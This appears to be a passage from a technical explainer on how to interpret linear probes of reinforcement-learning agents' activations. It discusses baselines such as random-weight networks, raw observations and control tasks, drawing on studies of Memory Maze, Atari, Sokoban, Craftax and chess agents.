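The table gives their average scores, with the conversions in brackets: R² for the object errors and rescaled accuracy for the walls.

| Model | Objects, 9×9 | Objects, 15×15 | Walls, 9×9 | Walls, 15×15 |
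|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 23.9 (0) | 64.8 (0) | 80.8% (0) | 78.3% (0) |
| Current image only, no memory | 17.2 (0.28) | 56.2 (0.13) | 84.1% (0.17) | 78.7% (0.02) |
| Best world model | 6.2 (0.74) | 33.8 (0.48) | 94.0% (0.69) | 80.5% (0.10) |
| Supervised oracle | 0.3 (0.99) | 9.2 (0.86) | 99.7% (0.98) | 88.5% (0.47) |

The best world model came from a version of Dreamer, an agent that learns by imagining the results of its actions. During training, this version kept its memory from one stretch of an episode to the next. The standard version reset its memory every 48 steps and had an object error of 8.3. The researchers trained the supervised oracle, another network, directly on the labels to provide an upper bound for models of that design.

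Raw accuracy understates how much worse the best model does on walls in the large maze than in the small one. It falls from 94.0% to 80.5%, but most wall tiles are the same in every maze, so a constant guess for each tile is already right about four times in five. The rescaled accuracy drops from 0.69 to 0.10, which means the probe recovered almost none of what varies between large mazes. The raw object errors, by contrast, overstate the decline. They grow more than fivefold, but distances are also longer in the large maze and the constant baseline's error nearly triples, so R² falls only from 0.74 to 0.48.

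The no-memory row shows that some of this R² needs no memory. On the small maze, a probe that reads only the current image reaches 0.28 for the objects, since an object is sometimes in view. The oracle row shows that an R² of 1 may be unattainable. On the large maze, even the oracle reaches only 0.47 for the walls, perhaps because 1,000 steps are too few to see every room, or because the network is too small to store them. The same limit applies to the grid agent, since no network can do much better than guessing before the goal first enters the agent's window. A low R² over all steps may therefore partly reflect how much of the recording comes from before that point.

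The points the agents collected agree with the converted scores. Dreamer with the longer memory training collected 33.2 points per episode in the small maze, close to the 34.8 of an agent that sees the whole map. In the large maze it collected 5.6 of a possible 87.7. When the researchers also let the training signal from the object probe change Dreamer's weights, its score in a 13 by 13 maze rose from 21.4 to 37.3, so poor memory for objects had apparently limited its score.

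Later models did better. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) reports an object error of 1.8 and a wall accuracy of 98.3% on the small maze for a model built from S5 layers, a newer kind of recurrent layer. These correspond to an R² of 0.92 and a rescaled accuracy of 0.91. On the large maze, the R² was 0.61 and the rescaled accuracy was 0.16. A related model with the older S4 layers had reached only 88.4% wall accuracy on the small maze, but its probe used a layer's output, while the S5 probe used the layer's memory. The improvement may come as much from that difference as from the new layers.

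*On Memory* (2025) used the Memory Maze dataset to compare how well world models recall earlier scenes. It measured some errors as the distance between a model's predicted internal vectors and the true ones. If all the vectors collapse to nearly the same value, this error becomes tiny because their variance is tiny, as with the door's loss. The study therefore also decoded each predicted vector into an image, encoded the image again and measured the error of the result.

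### When the mean is too easy to beat

A single mean for the whole dataset can be a weak baseline. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has completely unpredictable weather and two small islands, one warm on average and the other cold. The forecasts for each island are random draws from its own climate, so they have no skill. But when the two islands are pooled, the forecasts appear skillful on standard scores, and more so the further apart the climates are. This happens because the scores compare the forecasts with the average climate of both islands, and the forecasts beat that average just by being warmer for the warm island and colder for the cold one.

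The variance splits in the same way for a probe:

Var(y) = (average variance within groups) + (variance of the group means).

A predictor that knows only the group has an R² equal to the last term divided by Var(y).

Suppose the grid comes in two levels with different wall colors, equally common in the data, and the goal is always in columns 0 to 4 in one and 5 to 9 in the other. The variance of the goal's column over all the data is still 8.25, but within each level it is only 2. Guessing the mean for each level therefore gives an R² of 6.25/8.25 = 0.76. The probe with a loss of 1.65 has an R² of 0.80, which is only slightly better. Measured against each level's mean instead of the overall mean, its R² is 1 − 1.65/2 = 0.18. Most of its success could come from activations that encode the color of the walls.

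Hamill and Juras suggest combining the groups either by replacing the overall variance with the average variance within groups, or by computing a score for each group and averaging the scores. The first method is usually safer for probes. The second gives every group the same weight per row, so a single group with almost no variation can dominate the average with a huge negative score.

Time can act as a group in the same way, because recurrent networks often contain something like a clock. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents with an LSTM to pick up a red ball in a 7 by 7 grid. Episodes lasted at most 32 steps, and the reward shrank with every step, so knowing the time was useful. A linear probe predicted the step number from the LSTM's output with an R² of 0.84 on new maps, averaged over 20 training runs. The same kind of probe scored −0.19 on the raw observation.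 When Reveron-Fonseca erased the LSTM's memory at every step, in both training and testing, the score was 0.04.

A probe can use such a clock to help predict any variable that drifts over an episode. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes an extreme case, a maze in which the agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, so the step number determines its position. A probe for position would score perfectly on a network that only counts steps. With random starts the link is looser, but a competent agent still tends to be closer to the goal late in an episode than early on.

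The remedy is to use the mean label at each step number, computed from the training episodes, as the baseline. Few episodes reach the late steps, so it helps to group those steps together. Reveron-Fonseca's episodes lasted 9.5 steps on average, so a mean for step 30 alone would come from only a handful of failed episodes. If the label depends on both the level and the step number, a small regression on the two can replace a separate mean for every combination.

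These stricter baselines suit only some variables. If the goal never moves within a level, the level mean predicts its position exactly, so the researcher has to test on new levels and compare with the overall mean. A mean for each step also makes no sense when the variable is the step number itself. For a variable that changes within a level, such as the agent's distance from the goal, the baseline on held-out levels can be each level's own mean. This baseline is hard to beat because the probe never saw that mean, but it tests whether the probe tracks changes within a level.

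If a probe's R² on new episodes is clearly above zero, measured against whichever of these means fits the variable, the activations carry some information about the variable that a weighted sum can use. This doesn't show whether training put the information there. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, the probe for the step number reached an R² of 0.52 before training, when the LSTM's weights were still random, because a recurrent network's state drifts as it takes in inputs.

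## What a randomly initialised network already gives the probe

Reveron-Fonseca's result extends beyond clocks. A linear probe can decode many task variables to some degree from a network with random weights, sometimes nearly as well as from a trained network. The random-network baseline is the score of the same kind of probe on the same architecture with its initial, untrained weights. Only the difference between this score and the trained network's score can be an effect of training.

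### Why random weights let information through

The grid agent's hidden layer turns 27 inputs into 128 activations. Without the nonlinear step, it would compute h = A·o + c. If the 128 × 27 weights in A are random draws from a continuous distribution, the columns of A are linearly independent with probability one. Then for any weighted sum of the inputs, v·o, some probe weights w satisfy Aᵀw = v, so w·h equals v·o plus a constant. A linear probe on this random linear layer can therefore compute any function that a linear probe on the observation can. If a random layer is narrower than its input, different inputs can produce the same activations, though the inputs that occur in practice may still be easy to tell apart.

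The nonlinear step, max(0, ·), sets roughly half of the 128 sums to zero for each observation. The other 64 or so still outnumber the 27 inputs, so the observation can usually be recovered, although no longer with a single weighted sum. The layer also gives the probe nonlinear functions of the input that the probe could not compute itself. Suppose the code for a tile is 0 for floor, 1 for wall and 2 for the goal. In a weighted sum of the codes, a goal on any tile must contribute exactly twice as much as a wall there. A unit that computes max(0, code − 1) outputs 1 for the goal and 0 for the other two, so a weighted sum of such units can locate the goal. A random network almost certainly has no unit like this, but a weighted sum of many random units can approximate one.

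The approximation improves with width. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared small networks trained to recover a point in a square with untrained networks of the same width. With enough hidden units, a linear probe recovered the point from the untrained networks as well as from the trained ones. But the trained networks' activations lay on a plane, with almost all of their variance in two directions, while the untrained networks' activations lay on a saddle-shaped surface, with the variance spread over hundreds of directions. The paper therefore also measures how well the point predicts the activations, and this score separated trained from untrained networks at every width.

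A random recurrent network also keeps a trace of past inputs. In the simplest case, each unit multiplies its old value by a constant λ and adds a weighted sum of the new observation, so an observation from k steps ago contributes in proportion to λᵏ. After 20 steps, that factor is about one millionth for λ = 0.5 and 0.82 for λ = 0.99. A network with a range of λs holds recent observations in some units and older ones in others. The goal's column can therefore stay linearly decodable, even without training, for a while after the goal leaves the window.

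Reservoir computing uses this deliberately, leaving a random recurrent network fixed and training only the layers that read it. Wang, He and Jin (2026) tried the same with reinforcement-learning agents in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* In one task, the agent saw a single bit at the first step, then only zeros, and had to report the bit at the end. Agents with a frozen random GRU always succeeded at delays of up to 128 steps, as did agents with a trained GRU. With a frozen LRU, a recurrent layer that works much like the λ example, they managed 256 steps, compared with 512 for a trained one. Across 18 other memory settings, the average return was 0.464 with the frozen LRU and 0.458 with the trained one. The results from the first task show that the frozen networks retained the bit, but they don't show what a linear probe would have found, because the layers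 around the frozen memory were nonlinear and trained.

A random network's fading trace of past inputs doesn't include a running count of them, so the network probably gives a probe much less for a variable that the agent has to compute step by step, such as whether it has seen an even number of 1s. Wang, He and Jin mention earlier agents with frozen recurrent networks that failed at counting tasks. In Memory Maze, the untrained world model barely beat the constant baseline.

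### More usable information, but never more information

Training cannot give a layer information that the network never received. This follows from the data-processing inequality. If a network computes h from x, then

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who has x can compute h from it, so h cannot help to predict y in any way that x could not. For a recurrent agent, x is everything the network has received since the start of the episode. The limit is the same before and after training, as long as both networks receive the same inputs.

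On this measure a layer can at best lose nothing, which makes it hard to say what deep networks are good for. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't do that. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

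I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

Here H_V(y | h) is the lowest average value of −log P(y) that any predictor in V can reach when given h, and H_V(y) is the lowest it can reach without h. If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, it is the entropy of the labels minus the best cross-entropy a probe can achieve. For linear predictors scored by squared error, it is the reduction in squared error, which equals R² times the variance of the label. A goal-column probe with an R² of 0.80 thus extracts 0.80 × 8.25 = 6.6 units of usable information.

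Usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Decryption increases it, and so does the unit that separates goals from walls. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the new features only make existing information easier to use. Usable information can also shrink. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information about a variable but little that a simple probe can use. Training can therefore make a variable easier for a linear probe to read, make it harder to read, or remove it from the layer.

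### The goal's column before and after training

Suppose the researcher fits the goal-column probe to an untrained copy of the grid agent and gets a loss of 2.475.

| Predictor | Squared error | R² | Typical miss, in columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean | 8.25 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Probe on the untrained network | 2.475 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| Probe on the trained network | 1.65 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

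The random network left an error of 2.475, and training removed 0.825 of it, or one third. In general, this share is

1 − (trained loss)/(random loss) = (R²_trained − R²_random) / (1 − R²_random).

Reporting only the 0.80 would mislead most readers, who would take it as a measure of what the agent had learned to encode. The probe already reached seven eighths of that value before the agent received its first reward. Much of that presumably comes from steps with the goal inside the window, where a random layer passes on the goal's position.

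Ranking variables by R² alone can also hide which probes training improved most. If the R² of a probe for the agent's distance from the goal rises from 0.10 before training to 0.60 after, training has removed 56% of the probe's error. The distance probe is less accurate than the column probe, but training reduced its error by a larger share. For the step number in Reveron-Fonseca's agents, R² rose from 0.52 to 0.84, so training removed two thirds of the error.

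The share becomes unstable when the random network is already close to perfect. An improvement from 0.990 to 0.995 removes half of the error, but it could come from a slightly better penalty. It is safer to report both losses alongside the share.

### Making the comparison fair

Only the network's weights should differ between the two probes. The researcher should therefore record the trained agent's rollouts and feed the saved observations through the untrained network, along with the recorded actions if the network takes them as input. This keeps the labels and the split by episode the same. If the untrained network chose its own actions, it would wander, see the goal at different times and produce labels with a different variance, so the two R² values would come from different prediction tasks.

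The layer, its width and the kind of probe should also match. The penalty λ can differ between the two networks if the researcher chooses it by the same procedure for both. A researcher who picks the best of several layers for the trained network should do the same for the random one. Otherwise the trained network has an advantage because its score is the highest of several.

The score from a random network can also depend on the seed. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) is a good example of how to handle this, although it studies networks that turn recordings of behavior into vectors, not reinforcement-learning agents. It keeps each network's architecture, input and processing script, replaces the trained weights with the initialization from the original code, and repeats this with three or five seeds. For one network, hBehaveMAE, a linear classifier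 scored 16.2 points higher with trained weights than with random ones on one benchmark (uncertainty range 9.4 to 26.6) and 4.3 points higher on another. With a more elaborate classifier that works across time, the gaps were 13.9 and 2.7 points. A stronger probe can make up for some of what training did, so the size of the gap depends on the kind of probe used.

Papers should report the scale of the initial weights because it can change the baseline considerably. Suppose a recurrent network has h_t = tanh(W·h_{t−1} + U·o_t + b), and W stretches any vector by at most a factor of κ < 1. If two episodes have identical inputs after some step, the difference between their activations is multiplied by at most κ at every later step. After 20 steps, up to 12% of the difference can remain if κ = 0.9, but at most a millionth if κ = 0.5. A baseline with small recurrent weights would therefore make almost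 any remembered variable look learned. The scale makes no difference for a single layer of max(0, ·) units without bias terms, since doubling the weights doubles every activation and standardizing the activations removes that factor. The best choice is the initialization the agent started from.

### Random networks on Atari games

The Atari study by Anand and colleagues shows how high this baseline can be. They used 308 labels across the 22 games and trained each probe on 35,000 frames, with 5,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing. Every network had the same convolutional architecture, and each probe took 256 activations as input. The scores below are F1 scores on frames from a random agent.

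| Network | Breakout | Freeway | Mean of 22 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most frequent value) | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Random weights | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| ST-DIM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Anand and colleagues proposed ST-DIM, a method that trains a network to match parts of consecutive frames. Its mean score closes 79% of the gap between the majority guess and the network trained on the labels. The figure falls to 63% when the random network replaces the majority guess as the baseline, which is a smaller but still clear success.

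The variational autoencoder learns to compress frames and reconstruct them. Linear probes did worse on average on its features than on those of the same architecture with random weights. In Freeway, a game about crossing ten lanes of traffic, probes on the autoencoder did no better than always guessing the most common value. Anand and colleagues note that ignoring small objects adds little to the reconstruction loss of such models, because these objects cover few pixels. The random network has no such bias and keeps some information about the traffic, which training the autoencoder evidently removed or made unreadable to a linear probe.

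The baseline also varies widely between variables. For scores, clocks and lives, the random network's F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the majority guess. For small objects such as balls and missiles, it was 0.19, compared with 0.14. An average over variables can therefore hide which ones had a higher F1 because of training, so each variable needs its own baseline.

### When the trained network scores higher

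A trained score clearly above the spread of random seeds means that training made the variable easier for this probe to read at this layer. For example, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela's network, which had learned from games that an earlier version played against itself using search. On difficult puzzles that the network solves, they tried to predict where a piece would land two turns later, on the third move of the best line. Their probe was slightly more powerful than a linear one because it scored pairs of squares by multiplying their activations. It was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialized copy.

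The network receives the whole board, which fully determines the answer, so no layer can add information about it. A random network passes the board on, but working out the third move from it takes far more chess calculation than the probe can do. The 77-point gap has to come from calculation in the trained layers.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the probe to puzzles where the network's middle layers favor the right move but its final output does not. Accuracy was at most 79% on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Probes on random networks also did worse on these puzzles, so part of the drop probably reflects the puzzles themselves rather than weaker look-ahead by the network.

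Most gaps between trained and random networks are much smaller. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted direction from a trained world model with 0.647 accuracy, averaged over three seeds. Chance was 0.25, but a random encoder already reached 0.547, so training removed only 22% of the random encoder's errors. In one run, the score fell to 0.510 after 5,000 training steps before rising again. The study's results table has no random-encoder score for position, so it is unclear how much of the R² of about 0.3 for vertical position is due to training.

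Probing a network at several points during training also compares the trained network with its random initialisation, as long as the first probe is at step zero. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that predictions of their foraging agents' position improved during training, which random weights alone cannot explain.

### When the two scores are level

A probe can score the same on the random and trained networks even when the agent uses the variable, because the random network's score may leave no room for improvement. For example, the grid agent's own column is one of its 27 inputs, so the probe's R² should be close to 1 both before and after training, even though a competent agent needs its own column to decide which way to go.

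An agent can also rely on information that random weights preserve. In an extreme example, the memory layers of Wang, He and Jin's agents had the weights of an untrained network by design, so a probe on those layers might well score no better than the baseline. Yet the agents could not have reported the bit correctly without the information those layers preserved.

The agent may also keep only part of a variable, or a different form of it. Anand and colleagues probed agents trained on reward for 50 million frames per Atari game. In Pong, the probe's F1 score was 0.09 on the trained agent and 0.10 on a randomly initialised network. Yet the trained agent averaged 21 points, the maximum, which is hardly possible without information about the ball. Its policy output is a weighted sum of the same activations that the probe reads, so perhaps they encode whether the bat should move up or down rather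 than the exact coordinates that the probe had to predict.

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, found something similar in networks that learn to predict observations in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. An LSTM received a compressed version of 180 distance measurements and learned to predict the next one from 10,000 recorded games. The agent that played those games had learned from reward, but the LSTM did not. After training, linear probes could not read features of the game from the LSTM any better than from an untrained network, at least for features not included in the training loss.

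Zahorodnii then added the error of linear probes for the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation to the loss, so that the LSTM's weights changed to make these three readable. They became easier to decode. Other features did too, rising above the untrained level for the first time, possibly because they are closely tied to the three that the probes covered. The LSTM's predictions of the next observation also improved. The comparison shows only four networks for each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the original LSTM had learned to predict the game to some degree, even though its features were no more linearly decodable than those of a network with random weights.

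### When training lowers the score

A probe can score lower on a trained network than on the same network before training, because the trained network has discarded details it doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen demonstrated this with image classifiers in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They made pictures of objects with independently chosen shapes, textures and colors. Probes decoded all three features from untrained networks well above chance, and decoded color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard image classifier. Training a network on one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the other two harder to decode than before training. Those two remained above chance, so the networks had suppressed them only partly.

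Training can make even a useful variable less decodable than it was in the untrained network. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, color became almost perfectly decodable, while shape fell below its untrained level in some layers. The networks favored the feature that had been easier to decode before training. A random-network score may therefore also give some indication of which of two equally useful variables a network will come to encode, although Hermann and Lampinen tested this only on classifiers.

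Anand and colleagues' reward-trained agents usually scored below the baseline. The mean F1 was 0.27 for the agents and 0.38 for random networks on the same frames. The agents scored lower in 20 of the 22 games, tied in Asteroids and scored higher only in Tennis. These results cover one learning algorithm and one architecture, and Anand and colleagues call them preliminary.

The agents' game scores help to interpret the drop. In Boxing, the probe's F1 was 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the random network, but the agent averaged 93 points out of a possible 100, so useful compression is a plausible explanation. It is much less plausible in Montezuma's Revenge, where F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.07, about the same as the majority guess, and the agent never scored a point. The next largest drops were in Private Eye and Venture, where the agents also earned no positive reward. In these games, training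 seems to have destroyed information that the random network passed on, without replacing it with anything useful.

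## Comparing with the raw observation and with random labels

A random-network baseline shows how much of a probe's score comes from training the network, but part of the score can also come from what the probe itself learns. A probe may compute the variable from information already in the agent's observation. Training the same kind of probe directly on the observation shows how well it can predict the variable this way. A probe may also memorize an answer for each situation that recurs in the data, which researchers can measure by training it on random labels.

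### A probe on the observation

The input baseline is the score of a probe trained on the raw observation. Suppose the grid agent's observation marks the goal with a separate 0 or 1 for each of the 25 tiles in the window. When the goal is in the window, the goal's column is the agent's column plus an offset between −2 and 2. This is a weighted sum of the observation, so on these steps the input baseline has an R² of 1, and a probe on the activations can at best match it.

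If the data also include steps with the goal out of view, the probe on the observation does worse even on steps where the goal is visible. It has only one weight for the agent's column, but that weight should be 1 when the goal is in the window and close to 0 when it isn't. Hidden units can make the effective weight change, because a unit can stay at zero unless the window contains the goal. A probe on the activations may therefore beat the probe on the observation even if the network has no memory of the goal. Random hidden units can also produce part of this change, so a gain over the probe on the observation isn't necessarily due to training.

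The input baseline also depends on how the observation is coded. With the earlier code of 0 for floor, 1 for wall and 2 for the goal, a weighted sum has trouble telling a goal from walls, so the baseline does worse than it would with a more convenient code containing the same information. The baseline should use the numbers that the network receives. If their code is awkward, a second baseline with a more convenient code shows how much of the gain could come from recoding alone.

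### Future moves in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues used input baselines to test whether their Sokoban agent plans ahead. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), with three recurrent convolutional layers that each update three times before every move. Each layer's memory has 32 activations for every square of the 8 by 8 board. The agent has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. It learned from reward alone over 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

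Each square had two labels: the direction of the agent's next step onto it and the direction of the next box push off it. Each label was one of four directions or "never", which was correct for most squares. The smallest probes, called 1x1, read only the 32 activations at the square itself and have 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. The 3x3 probes also read the eight neighboring squares and have 1,440 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 steps) and tested them on 1,000 episodes (about 26,000 steps) from a separate set of levels.

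The baselines were 1x1 and 3x3 probes trained on the board. The agent receives the board as seven numbers per square, one for each state the square can be in, such as a wall or a box on a target. The table compares the F1 scores of these probes with those of probes trained on the agent's third layer. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers.

| Input to the probe | Agent's moves: "up" | Agent's moves: macro F1 | Box pushes: "up" | Box pushes: macro F1 |
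|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 1x1 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Layer 3, 1x1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Board, 3x3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Layer 3, 3x3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The zeros arise because a 1x1 probe on the board has only seven possible inputs and can learn only one answer for each. For an empty square, the best single answer is "never". The only direction this baseline predicted was "right", and that prediction was correct 27% of the time. It probably gave this answer for squares with a box on them, where "right" was slightly more common than the other three directions.

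Adding the neighboring squares doubles the baseline's macro F1 for the agent's moves, from 0.23 to 0.46, but raises the score from the activations only from 0.85 to 0.90. Neighboring squares contain useful clues, such as a wall to the left of a box, which prevents the agent from pushing the box left or right. A probe on one square of the board lacks these clues, but the activations at one square already include them because each convolution mixes a square with its neighbors and the network applies many convolutions before every move.

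Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its expectation about a square at that square's position in the network. Probes on 5x5 and 7x7 patches showed the same pattern. The conclusion fits the first layer less well. The larger patch raised the F1 for "up" there from 0.76 to 0.86, so some of that layer's information was evidently in neighboring positions.

Even the largest of these baselines is only a weighted sum, which can't solve a Sokoban level. If a probe on the agent's activations beats it, the agent's layers did calculations that the baseline could not, but these need not have been planning. A probe on a network that recognizes common patterns of walls and boxes might also beat it.

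Another experiment provides better evidence of planning. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps. The board didn't change, so a probe on the board would have given the same answers throughout. The macro F1 from the activations rose over the 15 updates the network made while it waited. The improvement must have come from the network's continued computation.

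Probes for other labels about the future did not beat the baseline as clearly. Probes that read a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the whole board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan by listing its next actions in order, but the result rules out only lists that a linear probe can decode.

### Steering with the probe's weights

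These scores alone don't show that the agent uses what the probes read. Bush and colleagues tested this with interventions, which means that they changed activations on purpose to see whether the agent's behavior would change as predicted. A 1x1 probe has a vector of 32 weights for each answer. To make the network represent a square as "up", for instance, they added the vector for "up" to the 32 activations at that square:

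g′ = g + w_up.

They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and they added the vector for the direction leading into the long route at the start of that route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the average success rates over 200 levels of each type and five probes, with the rates for random vectors in brackets.

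| Change in behavior | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors succeeded fairly often, and their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for walking in layer 3. The evidence is therefore weakest for pushing in layer 1 and strongest for pushing in layer 3.

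An agent might also take a worse route because the added vectors disrupted its computation. Disruption is less likely to explain the results in another 200 levels, all of which the agent failed without added vectors. In these levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocked a corridor that the agent still needed. Adding suitable vectors to a suitable layer led the agent to solve levels of this kind.

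In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a DRC agent's plan affects its behavior. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) traced plans to particular channels of the network. A high activation in one of these channels at a square means that the agent will push a box in that channel's direction when the box is there. This explains why a probe can do so well with the activations at a single square.

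AI agents can now repeat much of the analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI agents the game and the trained network, without internet access, and asked whether the network plans. On average, the team recovered 76% of the original study's findings, and it did better on probing than on interventions. The underlying models may have seen the original paper in training, but other systems built on some of the same models recovered at most 19%, so recall alone probably doesn't explain the result.

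### Goals in Craftax

The blog post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar approach that failed. It studied a transformer with about five million weights that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for a series of achievements. The transformer also receives a buffer of past observations.

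Linear probes on the activations predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make it clear what it should do next. Adding the probes' weight vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

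The post's author concludes that the activations "contain no additional information about goals relative to the agent's observation" and that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probes support only the narrower claim that a weighted sum of the activations predicted these labels no more accurately than a weighted sum of the observation.

When the agent is standing next to a tree and has no wood, a probe on the observation can predict that it will gather wood. A probe on the activations would match that accuracy whether the agent used an internal variable for "get wood" to choose its actions or simply reacted to nearby trees. A better test would use steps where the observation doesn't determine the next goal, such as when wood and stone are equally close and equally useful. If the activations predicted the agent's choice on those steps and the observation didn't, the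 agent would probably have something like a goal.

The failed steering is additional evidence for the author's view, since the same method worked in Sokoban. But when the observation predicts the goal so well, a probe may detect a nearby tree instead of the goal of getting wood. Changing the activations it uses might not redirect the agent, even if other activations encode a goal. The strength of the intervention also matters, since vectors that Bush and colleagues scaled too far up or down worked less well in Sokoban.

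The author redirected the agent by changing its weights. The author trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies on the new tasks, so a small part of the network can determine what the agent pursues. This doesn't settle whether the agent's activations encode a goal while it plays, and the author calls these results inconclusive about goal-relevant information in the agent.

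### What the activations add to the observation

Two probes can have the same accuracy and be right on different steps. Subtracting one score from the other then hides what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the probe both inputs at once. For an agent with observation o and activations h, the gain is

Perf([o; h]) − Perf([o; 0]),

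where Perf is the probe's score on test data and [o; h] is the two lists of numbers joined into one. In the second term, zeros replace the activations.

For example, suppose the goal is in view on half of the steps. The observation gives the goal's exact column on those steps, the activations give it on the others, and each has a neutral value the rest of the time. A probe on either input alone explains half of the variance, so both probes have an R² of 0.5 and the difference is zero. A probe on both inputs can add them and reach an R² of 1, so the conditional gain is 0.5.

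Conditional probing estimates how much usable information about the variable a given type of probe can get from h beyond what it can already get from o. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to the two contextual layers of ELMo, a language model, using the model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. For parts of speech, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop between the layers came from information that the word vectors already contained.

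Any simple predictor can serve as the baseline in place of the raw observation. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured how strongly a plan still affects a language-model agent's internal state as the agent carries out household tasks in a text simulation. The effect fades with each action, so the number of actions since the plan predicts much of it. This number alone gave an R² of 0.575 on new tasks, compared with 0.847 for a probe on the activations. The study then removed the part of the label that the number of actions explained, and the probe still predicted the rest with an R² of 0.566.

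A conditional gain can come from features that a network with random weights would also provide. A stricter test computes the gain again with an untrained network's activations in place of h and compares the two gains. With little data, the extra inputs can cause overfitting and make the gain negative. A gain of zero, like the tie in Craftax, does not show that the agent ignores the variable, because an agent can use a variable that a probe could also read from its observation.

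### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with enough weights can learn a separate answer for each recurring situation, even if the activations only identify the situation and don't organize it in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this in language models. For the task of labeling parts of speech, their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The only way to do well is to recognize each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is

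selectivity = (accuracy on the real task) − (accuracy on the control task).

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its small advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorize. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

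Selectivity also differed between networks where probe accuracy was nearly equal. A linear probe had 96.6% accuracy and a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, and 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words.

For the grid agent, the equivalent of a word could be the goal's tile. The researcher gives each of the 100 tiles a random number and trains a probe to predict the number for the current goal. With R² in place of accuracy, the expected control score has a simple form. The 100 random numbers, with their mean subtracted, can vary in 99 independent directions. If the activations let a weighted sum read k independent functions of the goal's tile, and there is plenty of data, the probe can match k of those directions, so

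expected control R² = k/99.

Suppose the activations encode the goal's row and column as two weighted sums and contain nothing else about the goal. Then k is 2 and the control R² is about 0.02. The probe for the real column has an R² of 1, so its selectivity is 0.98. Suppose instead that the network has one unit for each tile, active only when the goal is on that tile. One weighted sum of these units gives the column perfectly, and another gives the random numbers perfectly, so the selectivity is 0 even though the network encodes the goal's position exactly.

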